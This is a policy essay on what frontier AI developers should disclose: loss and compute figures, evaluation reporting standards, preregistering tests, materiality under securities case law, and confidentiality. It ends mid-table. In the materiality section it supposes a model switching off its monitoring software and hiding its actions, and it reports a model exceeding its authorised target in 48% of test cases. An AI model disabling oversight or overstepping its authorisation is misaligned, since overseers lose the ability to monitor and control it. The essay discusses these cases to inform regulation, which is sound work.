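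In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, Kaplan argued that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

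Older models illustrate the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.88, but scored 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

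In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Such a limit might therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading closed models, especially if a limit left developers with no other way to improve.

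*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can also favour the less accurate model. For example, two models might answer the same two questions, each with two possible answers. One model gives the right answer a probability of 51% both times, so it gets both right, with a perplexity of 1.96. The other gives the right answers 99% and 40%, so it gets the second question wrong, but its perplexity is better, at 1.59, because it gave the first right answer such a high probability.

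The more immediate difficulty for a disclosure law is comparing companies. Each developer measures loss with its own code and its own test text, so for now outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not the losses themselves. Developers also split text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total loss on a passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first has a loss per token 30% higher. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing each model's total loss by the same number of tokens. A regulator could go further and keep its own collection of recent, unpublished text for every developer to test on.

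Kaplan favours several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of these could replace compute in deciding whom a law covers, because a developer can't know them until it has trained the model. Loss would still be useful to include in the filing. If two models had the same pre-training compute and the newer one had a clearly lower loss on the same text, the improvement must have come from better methods or data.

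## What should a report of evaluation results contain?

A single number can describe a model's training compute if the law defines the term precisely, but a test score needs more explanation. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz quoted results from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, showing that the same model scored 70.3% on the test's standard setup. Both scores are accurate, so a law that required only "the result" would let the developer choose which one to report.

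### How the setup changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 gives a model a series of simple games whose rules and goals it must work out by making moves and watching what happens. Some games take hundreds of moves, so results depend heavily on what the model can remember. The software around the model (the "harness") controls this. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. An adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

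ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a full set of scores for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, the model scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort and, oddly, 35.2% with no reasoning. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every level and 99.9% at best, the
score that opened OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

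OpenAI has a reasonable case for the adapted harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same treatment. But a regulator worried about misuse should care more about the higher score, since a capable attacker would use the best harness available. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. A law could likewise require developers to report, with labels, the best score they obtained and, where a common setup exists, the score on that setup.

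### How many tries?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The paper also estimates how often a model would get every answer right if it tried all four versions four times each, and here the same five models averaged 86%.

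Requiring consistency also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries had to succeed.

Readers can't work out a model's accuracy on a single try from the share of questions it gets right on all 16 tries, or vice versa. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been spread randomly across questions, it would have got about 70% of them right on all 16 tries (0.978^16). It got 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions.

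For a dangerous ability, the chance of at least one success is often more useful to report than the average success rate. If a model breaks into a computer network on 5% of its attempts, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. A report should give the number of attempts and the success rate per attempt, and state whether its headline figure measures average success, consistent success or at least one success.

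### What else a reader needs to know

Model names are not precise enough to identify what someone tested. Before Kelly and colleagues began their final runs, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers left the older model out, but a less careful tester could have published the new model's score under the old one's name. Tests change too. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after GPT-6 Astra's launch. A form should identify the exact versions of the model and the test, including the test's scoring rules.

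The report should also state whether the model's safeguards were on. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its attempts in Humanity's First Exam. Humanity's First Exam counted refusals as failures, which lowered the model's consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. In a test of weapons knowledge, refusals would make a model look safer, even though a user who got around the safeguards might find it very capable. OpenAI's launch announcement reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra, but left unclear whether GPT-6 Astra had its safeguards on.

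A failure rate of 0% also means little without the number of attempts. If a model has no failures in 20 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), compared with about 0.3% if it has none in 1,000.

Human scores help readers interpret a model's score, but a report should explain them just as fully. People answered 90.8% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. Even that score was raised by the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least three of four people had solved, and people scored 80.3% on the larger set before this filter. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86% for consistency.

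A report should also state who ran the test. Kelly and colleagues work for Google, whose models were among those they ranked, and they used a Google model to grade the answers. They had an Anthropic model check the answers marked wrong, and it judged only 3% of them to be possibly correct. OpenAI's models took the top two places, so there is little sign of favouritism, but readers can judge this only because the paper discloses Google's role.

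### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. All the information must be in one document, so that readers don't have to search other papers for details such as the baseline.

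STREAM asks for everything in the list above and for easily overlooked details such as a sample question, how closely human graders agreed, and how much time staff had to interpret the results before release. It also asks what score would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability, and whether the testers set that threshold before the run. In one of its example answers, a developer states in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because novices with a science degree score 60%. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for more tests.

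Developers can leave out hazardous details if they show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a useless test. This limits what a law could achieve by adopting STREAM, although experts could at least see from the description that the test was useless.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are now old, and their reports predate the standard. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave a sample question, a full description of elicitation, or the results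 that would have changed its conclusion.

Individual tests were documented less thoroughly than these totals suggest. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met five of 19. Developers could have improved their reports a lot just by copying each other. For a virology test, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

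The o3 report shows how a missing detail can hide progress. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on that virology test in the format OpenAI used, in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators recommended a harder format that requires every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and the recommendation came after its report, so this was not concealment. But a reader who didn't know that scores on the easier format might have reached their ceiling would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving laboratory problems.

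All three graders had helped write STREAM, and applying it took some judgement. The graders showed the companies their assessments before finalising them. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### Registering an evaluation in advance

A complete report can still mislead if the developer ran other tests and left them out, or set its threshold after seeing the score. Medical registries address this by recording a study's plan before the study begins. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts the idea to AI. Its six phases are setting goals, designing the evaluation, writing a project plan, collecting data, analysing it, and drawing conclusions. Before collecting data, evaluators submit the plan to a repository that date-stamps it. After drawing conclusions, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

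Evaluators can still depart from their plan or explore something unexpected, as long as they disclose it. They can register the plan publicly or show it only to a regulator or review board. For models still in development, Carro and colleagues suggest naming in advance one set of tests to track progress during development and another for the finished model.

The paper acknowledges that the protocol suits high-stakes evidence, such as an audit, but may be counterproductive for exploratory work, routine tests and evaluations on very short timelines. That last exception is awkward because developers often test frontier models in a hurry. There is also little evidence that the protocol works in practice, since the paper applies it only to five existing studies, after the fact, and to one hypothetical case.

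### A sample registry entry

The table shows how an entry might look for one test of hacking ability. The developer, the test and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Filed on 1 March, before the run | Added on 19 March, after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Release candidate 14, with a digital fingerprint of its weights | Same |
| Test | 40 simulated company networks, version 2.1 | Same |
| Who runs it | Outside evaluator, paid by the developer | Same |
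| Elicitation | Coding tools, maximum reasoning effort, up to 20 million tokens per attempt | As planned |
| Safeguards | Off | Off |
| Attempts | 10 per network | 400 in total; evaluator repeated 20 after a server fault |
| Main measure | Networks the model takes over at least once | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval | 7% to 29% |
| Human baseline | Professional testers, one day per network, on 10 of the 40 | People: 7 of 10. Model: 2 of 10 |
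| Threshold | 5 or more networks: no release until outsiders have tested the safeguards | Threshold crossed |
| Unplanned results | None | 9 of 40 with five times as many tokens |
| Decision | Due by 22 March | Release postponed |

Suppose this developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it can take control of a quarter of such networks. A quarter of the 40 tested is ten, but the cutoff for ruling out the danger has to be lower to allow for chance. If the model took control of four, the confidence interval would reach 23%, and the developer could fairly rule out the danger. With five, the interval would reach 26%, which is above the framework's threshold.

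The six networks came from only 14 successful attempts out of 400. Without the entry, the developer could have truthfully reported a success rate of 3.5% and released the model, but it had already committed to a different measure.

### Where AI testing differs from medicine

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may update its model every week, and registering a new plan for each update would be pointless paperwork. The developer could register the plan once and add a line for each version it tests. The plan would state when an old result still counts. For example, a result could still count after a small update if the model's score on ten of the 40 networks has not risen. A substantially modified model would need the full test, just as substantial modification already triggers a new transparency report in California.

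Exploratory tests also far outnumber planned ones, and engineers may run dozens in a day. The law should require registration only for tests that a release decision depends on. American law similarly exempts most small early medical trials from its reporting requirements. To stop developers from calling every test exploratory, the AI law should also require at least one registered test for each danger named in the developer's framework.

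A developer should still have to report any exploratory result that crosses a registered threshold, because a single success can show that a model has a dangerous ability. A model's failure on an exploratory test should never be enough to justify release, because the model could still have the ability.

Medical journals first enforced trial registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials. AI developers don't need journals, but they do need to release their products, so the law could enforce registration at release. A registry could issue a number as soon as a developer fills in the required fields, and the law could require the transparency report to list the number for each test. Releasing a model without these numbers would then be a violation that anyone could spot. Registration would not be a licence, because the registry would not judge the test plan. A developer could still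 register a weak test, but experts could criticise it before the release.

Publishing a test can spoil it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. Some questions are also too hazardous to publish. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. A registry could similarly publish a summary and one sample question, with sensitive parts blacked out. The evaluator would keep the full test, and the public entry would include the test's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one word would change the code, so an auditor could later confirm that nobody had altered the test.

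AI tests are much quicker and cheaper to run than clinical trials. A developer could run a test in secret on Monday, see a good result, register the test plan on Tuesday and run the test again on Wednesday. This would be much harder if an outside evaluator withheld the questions until the developer had registered the plan.

### Models that only the developer uses

A rule tied to release misses models that a company uses only internally, perhaps to write the code for its next model. California requires confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use but lets developers decide most of the content. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internally used models. The list also covers models sold to the public if the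 developer uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data.

The four disclosures they would put first are:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- which safeguards apply to internal use
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

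The last item is the only one that requires a number, and it needs a definition of "reviewed", because an engineer who approves 200 changes in an hour has technically reviewed them all. Asking for the review method helps, and a regulator could also ask for the median review time per change.

Charnock and colleagues propose requiring a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators or trusted outside evaluators would get the sensitive details, such as how much computing power the internal models use. They admit that nobody has yet defined what counts as a significant change. They also think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report would leave a written record. That seems optimistic for models that outsiders can't use, since few people could contradict the record.

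Registration could work for internal models if a law required developers to register their tests before making a model widely available to staff, as they would before a public release. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before giving staff wide access to it.

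## Which facts are material?

A developer could fill in every field of a required report correctly and still mislead readers by omitting something it knows that the form doesn't cover. Laws usually deal with this through a general ban on false or misleading statements, limited to *material* ones to keep trivial errors out of court. SB 53 contains such a ban but does not define "materially". American judges have spent decades defining the word in securities law, so their definition is the natural place to start.

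### What would a reasonable investor want to know?

The basic test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC, proposed to acquire the company by exchanging its own securities for TSC's shares. The two companies told shareholders that an investment bank considered the terms fair, partly because National's securities were worth substantially more than the TSC shares. They did not mention a second letter, in which the bank valued one part of the package, warrants to buy National's shares at a fixed price, at about $3.50 each rather than the market price of $5.25. At that lower value, the premium for owners of TSC's common stock fell from 22% to 2%.

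A lower court had ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard would frighten managers into burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it doesn't have to be important enough to change the vote.

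The Court then declined to rule that the missing letter was material. The companies argued plausibly that, even with the cheaper warrants, the premium was still 14% at the share prices when they agreed the terms. A trial would have to settle whether shareholders had been misled.

Many important facts concern events that may never happen. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), Basic had denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, then accepted an offer. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court disagreed, and held that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude. If a merger would raise a $30 share to $50, even a 10% chance of it is worth $2 a share. Investors would want to know about the talks even though a merger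 is unlikely.

The Court suggested judging the probability by what senior people did, such as passing board resolutions or instructing bankers. Similar evidence would help with AI, where nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe with any confidence. If executives postponed a release because of a test result, their company could hardly argue later that the result was trivial.

Basic also argued that merger talks need secrecy. The Court replied that the need for secrecy affects whether a company has a duty to disclose a fact, not whether the fact is material. A recipe for a pathogen may be too dangerous to publish, but a model's ability to produce the recipe is still material.

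### Rare but alarming results

The case closest to an AI evaluation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam, which investors said made up about 70% of its sales. According to their complaint, a Colorado doctor had seen ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. Matrixx nevertheless forecast that revenue would rise more than 50%. It warned investors that product liability claims could hurt the business, without mentioning that two people had already sued. Its shares fell 12% after a report that the FDA was looking into complaints.

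The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that side-effect reports cannot be material unless there are enough of them to be statistically significant. Reichertz's *A MATRIXX Revolution, Part II* quotes the Court's reasoning that doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence, so reasonable investors sometimes would too. But the FDA logged nearly 500,000 such reports in 2009, and the Court did not expect companies to disclose them all. It required "something more", which could come from the source, content and context of the reports. According to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*, the most damaging fact was a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam of causing the problem, when Matrixx had not conducted any.

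Suppose testers run a new AI model 400 times, and in two of those runs it switches off the software that monitors it. The previous model never did this in 400 runs. The difference is not statistically significant, because if the two models were equally likely to do it, two incidents would both come from the new model about a quarter of the time. Under the reasoning in *Matrixx*, the developer could not dismiss the result for that reason alone.

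A log can record exactly what the model did, which makes it stronger evidence than the Zicam reports in one respect. People lose their sense of smell for many reasons, including colds, so the doctors could not be sure that the spray had caused the loss. Even with a log, the developer may not know why the model acted as it did or whether it would do so outside a test. The "something more" might be that the model tried to hide its actions, or that the developer had told customers its models never interfere with monitoring. If a fault in the test software caused the behavior, there might be nothing worth reporting.

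*Matrixx* is much less useful if the developer has said nothing about monitoring, because the main anti-fraud rule does not cover pure silence. The Court said companies can control what they must disclose "by controlling what they say to the market".

### California's ban on misleading statements

The California Legislature prohibited every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Only large developers face the civil penalty. A false score on a coding test would probably fall outside the ban unless the developer used it to support a claim about catastrophic risk.

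The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless after ignoring its own testers' warnings may have acted in good faith but not reasonably. SB 53 is stricter here than the main securities fraud rule, which generally covers only lies and recklessness. But the exception protects a developer that ran a sensible test, reported it accurately and later turned out to be wrong, which is fair when the science is so unsettled.

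### Whose judgement counts?

A court could borrow the investor test for SB 53, but it would have to replace the investor with a different decision-maker. The statute aims to give "the government and the public" accurate information, and it does not count a fall in share value toward the property damage that makes a risk catastrophic. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court described a broader version of the test, taken from tort law, under which a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do, so the result depends on who is deciding.

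Some disclosure laws serve customers who are choosing which model to buy. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's separate law on training data, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. xAI, which had challenged the law, appealed. But what customers want to know is a poor guide to which facts matter for catastrophic risk. A law firm choosing a model to summarise contracts has little commercial reason to care whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent.

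The people at risk have the most to lose, but they usually have no decision to make because they don't buy the model or vote on its release. If a fact were material whenever they would like to know it, almost anything alarming would qualify, and the law would return to the test of whether a fact "might" be important.

A public safety official is the best replacement for the reasonable investor. A fact would then be material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable official would consider it important in deciding whether to investigate, issue a warning or take other action. The test has to include investigations and warnings because SB 53 gives no official the power to block a release. Even the investor test sometimes depends on what a regulator would do. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* explains that investors might want to know about side-effect reports disturbing enough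 to prompt FDA action or costly lawsuits. The people at risk still matter when it is unclear whether a fact is material, because the Court in *TSC* thought it appropriate to resolve doubts in favour of those the law protects.

### What the Cruise case adds

Whether a statement is false can depend on how precisely a company words it. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) discusses *Shamoon v. GM*, a lawsuit by investors over Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car unit. Cruise executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4", and the company argued that the terms meant the same thing. In March 2025, a federal court in Michigan disagreed. It held that investors could not sue over "fully driverless", because they would take it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. "Level 4" has a technical definition in a published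 industry standard, so the court could compare that claim with what the cars could do.

An AI developer that says it tests its models "rigorously" is similarly hard to prove wrong. If it instead says that a model scored below the biological weapons threshold in its framework, an investigator can check the threshold and the test log. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements because it is harder to measure against a definition. That is sensible advice for their clients, but it leaves the public with claims nobody can check. A legislature can prevent this by defining the terms and requiring developers to use them in their reports.

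The same case shows how a regulatory filing can expose a misleading public statement. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to give regulators a full account. The public learned what had happened only after California suspended the company's permit. The court compared the two accounts and found that they differed enough to support investors' allegations that Cruise's statements were false and that it had the state of mind required for fraud. This preliminary ruling let parts of the case continue but did not decide whether Cruise had committed fraud.

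New AI laws will create many more records of this kind. New York will require confidential risk summaries and incident reports, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements in them. Connecticut has passed a law requiring large frontier developers to give their directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. If a chief executive told investors that staff had raised no serious concerns, a summary listing six would be strong evidence that the company knew the statement was false. But someone has to see both documents to notice the contradiction, and California exempts its confidential risk summaries from public records requests.

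### General standards and fixed triggers

The alternative to a general standard is to list events that a developer must report whether or not it thinks they are important. The list might include a change of more than 10% in a reported compute figure, a score that crosses a capability threshold and a failed safeguard test.

In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that a rule treating any single fact as decisive will cover too much or too little. SB 53's triggers are an example of covering too little. A critical safety incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but not during a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The model that switched off its monitor twice in 400 runs would therefore not trigger an incident report if the testers had been trying to provoke that behaviour. Even outside a test, the deception counts only if it shows "materially increased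 catastrophic risk", so the developer still has to judge materiality.

But general standards are slow to enforce. The shareholder in *TSC* sued in December 1969, and in June 1976 the Supreme Court sent the case back because nobody had yet properly decided whether the omissions were material. A dispute that long would outlast several generations of AI models. An official applying a fixed trigger might only need to compare two numbers.

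Securities law uses both specific disclosure requirements and a general standard. National and TSC were specifically required to disclose any recent change in who controlled TSC, and they also had to avoid misleading shareholders about anything else. An AI law could likewise set triggers for the dangers that legislators can foresee and a general standard for the rest. Three examples show why it would need both.

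Understating compute by 20% may not matter much to an official if the developer used 5 × 10^26 operations and reports 4 × 10^26, since both figures are far above California's threshold. But if it used 1.2 × 10^26 and reports 9.6 × 10^25, the same percentage error makes a frontier model look exempt. The general standard rightly treats the two cases differently. SB 53's ban might cover neither, because a compute figure alone is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk, whereas a claim that the model is too small to pose such a risk would be one.

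A 10% trigger would require a correction in both cases. The first correction might not be very useful, but it would take the developer almost no effort. The developer's reasons would matter only under the general standard. An honest mistake over which operations to count might qualify for an exception like California's, but a developer that changed its counting method to get below the threshold would struggle to show good faith.

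Suppose a developer reports that its model gave novices no measurable help with a laboratory task, but omits a second test, with better tools, in which the model doubled their success rate. The omitted test resembles the bank's second letter in *TSC*, and here too there might be an explanation, such as a scoring error that invalidated the test. Without one, the omission would be material to almost any official, and the published result would be misleading.

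This might not set off any of the three triggers. The second score might still be below the threshold, and the test did not involve a safeguard. A fourth trigger could require developers to report every test that points to a different conclusion from a published one, but they would have to judge which tests those are. The general standard is more useful here, especially if developers must keep records of the tests they leave out.

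**A dangerous-capability score just under the threshold.** A developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it can complete 25% of a set of tasks. The model completes 12 out of 50, or 24%, and the developer reports that it "remained below the threshold". That is true, and the trigger does not apply. But with only 50 tasks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be between 14% and 37%. If the previous model completed only four tasks, an official would also want to know how quickly the ability was growing.

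Under the general standard, the score is probably material, but the developer could argue that it honestly applied a threshold it had already published, and a court might accept that. The law could avoid this argument by requiring developers to publish the score, the number of tasks and the threshold for every such test, whether or not the model passed. Readers could then see that one more completed task would have put the model over the threshold.

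## What may stay confidential?

A developer may have good reasons not to publish information that a public safety official would want. Rivals could profit from trade secrets, some details would make a model easier to steal or tamper with, and some test results would help attackers. These concerns apply very differently to compute, parameter counts and evaluation results, so a law shouldn't treat all three alike.

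### Which facts are worth hiding?

Knowing that a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train gives an attacker almost no help in stealing or misusing it. The figure is more useful to rivals, because together with the model's test scores it shows how efficient the developer's methods are. A company that needed twice as much compute to reach the same scores would learn that a better method exists, though not what it is. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of how a developer divides its compute could also reveal its research strategy, or alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before release. That is a good reason to keep information about models in development confidential, but a much weaker reason to withhold the total for a model already on sale.

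The number of active parameters helps rivals estimate what each answer costs to produce, and therefore how far the developer could cut its prices. The total number reveals the approximate size of the model file, which a thief who can reach the file can see anyway. Parameter counts may be hard to defend as trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that a trade secret must actually be secret and be valuable because it is secret. The EU's AI Act already entitles businesses that build on a model to know its number of parameters. A developer could require those customers to keep the number confidential, but enforcing this gets harder with every new customer.

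Evaluation results vary the most in how dangerous they are to publish. A score alone gives attackers little that they couldn't discover by trying the model. But a transcript in which the model works out how to grow a pathogen is dangerous in itself, and so is a prompt that reliably gets past the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed descriptions of safeguards could help human adversaries and misaligned models evade them. A law can require developers to publish scores while letting them withhold the questions, transcripts and working attacks. If a safeguard fails in testing, the developer could disclose the failure after fixing it, as software companies often do with security flaws.

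A developer may also lose customers over a bad score. That isn't a good reason for secrecy, because a rival can't use the score to build anything.

### What do rivals already know?

Epoch AI has compute estimates for only some models, and they are too rough to reveal much. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 operations could be off by a factor of 30, so the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^27.

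Competitors can probably estimate a model's training compute better than Epoch AI can. They use similar chips, know from their own training runs how much compute a given result takes, and hire one another's engineers. They can also time a model's answers and compare its prices with their own costs. Nobody outside these companies knows how good their guesses are. But if a rival can already guess a model's compute to within a factor of three, publishing the figure in bands that wide would give the public a great deal of information while revealing almost nothing new to the rival.

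### Who should see what?

A law can require developers to disclose a fact to some readers without making it public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a system. Only governments would receive details of compute, architecture and training methods. Risk assessments, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that shared their own. Two of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would be among the companies reporting.

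This arrangement makes sense for training runs that are under way or planned, which the proposal covers. It is too strict for the total compute of a released model, which is less dangerous to publish than many of the test results. A disclosure law could instead set three levels of access:

| Subject | Public summary | Confidential filing | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Range at release, exact figure a year later | Exact figure, counting method and breakdown by stage | Training logs, chip records and bills |
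| Parameter count | Total and active, rounded | Exact counts and bits per parameter | Model configuration files |
| Evaluation results | Score, attempts, threshold and main test conditions | Full report, including hazardous findings | Questions, transcripts and raw results |
| Internal models | Short summary of uses and safeguards | Abilities, share of compute and known weaknesses | Monitoring records and staff interviews |

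Confidential filings are safe only if the agency that holds them can protect them, and an agency with every developer's secrets would be an obvious target for spies. Kolt and colleagues therefore want recipients to have strong information security. They also want recipients to have the expertise to understand a filing, the legal power to act on it and independence from the companies. They suggest splitting the information between a cybersecurity agency and a biosecurity agency.

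Anthropic has voluntarily tried something like the third level. It gave the evaluator METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the report's argument and the redactions in the public version. For a later review of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that the public version omitted. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also supplied an internal review, some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and the questions from a staff survey.

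METR (2026) had this access and still stated publicly that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and the way Anthropic had framed it. People who couldn't see the evidence to judge it themselves therefore learned that a qualified reader found it weak. A law would have to guarantee reviewers the right to publish their opinions, because otherwise a developer that dislikes a review can choose a different reviewer next time.

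### California's redaction rule

SB 53 lets developers redact parts of the documents they must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A useful description of a redaction tells readers what kind of information is missing and whether it matters. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what had been redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer describes its own redactions and nobody has to approve them. A description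 such as "Removed to protect trade secrets" might be enough. An investigator can compare the published version with the unredacted copy kept for five years, but only by asking for it.

Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* contains a similar rule, under which developers would "briefly" identify and justify their redactions. But it would also let them redact "confidential business information", a much looser category than trade secrets. This could cover a planned price change or an embarrassing internal dispute. California left that category out, and other legislatures should too.

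SB 53 protects confidential filings more strongly by exempting incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use of models, and employees' reports from California's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised and combined information about incidents. Since only a few companies are large frontier developers, the office may have to omit nearly all useful detail to keep them anonymous.

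### Publishing late or publishing a range

Developers can make a sensitive number less useful to rivals by publishing it late. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay before a developer reveals how an internal model is related to its public ones. A compute figure published a year after a model's release would still help researchers separate the effects of bigger training runs from those of better methods. But it would be too late for an official deciding whether to investigate the model, and newer models might have replaced it by then.

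Developers can publish a range immediately. If the law used bands of 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^26 to 10^27, and so on, readers could see that a model was above California's threshold and roughly how it compared with others. They couldn't make finer comparisons, because two models in the same band could differ almost threefold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, that gap is as large as a year of progress. For compute, the two approaches work best together, with a band published at release and the exact figure a year later.

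Neither delayed disclosure nor reporting in ranges suits evaluation results. A late result can't inform the decision to release a model, and a range can hide how close the model came to a danger threshold. If the threshold is 25%, a range of 10% to 25% would cover both a model that scored 11% and one that scored 24%.

### When can a law make a company speak?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right not to speak, so a company can challenge a law that makes it publish facts about its products. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the tests a court might apply, and the choice of test often decides the case.

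| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
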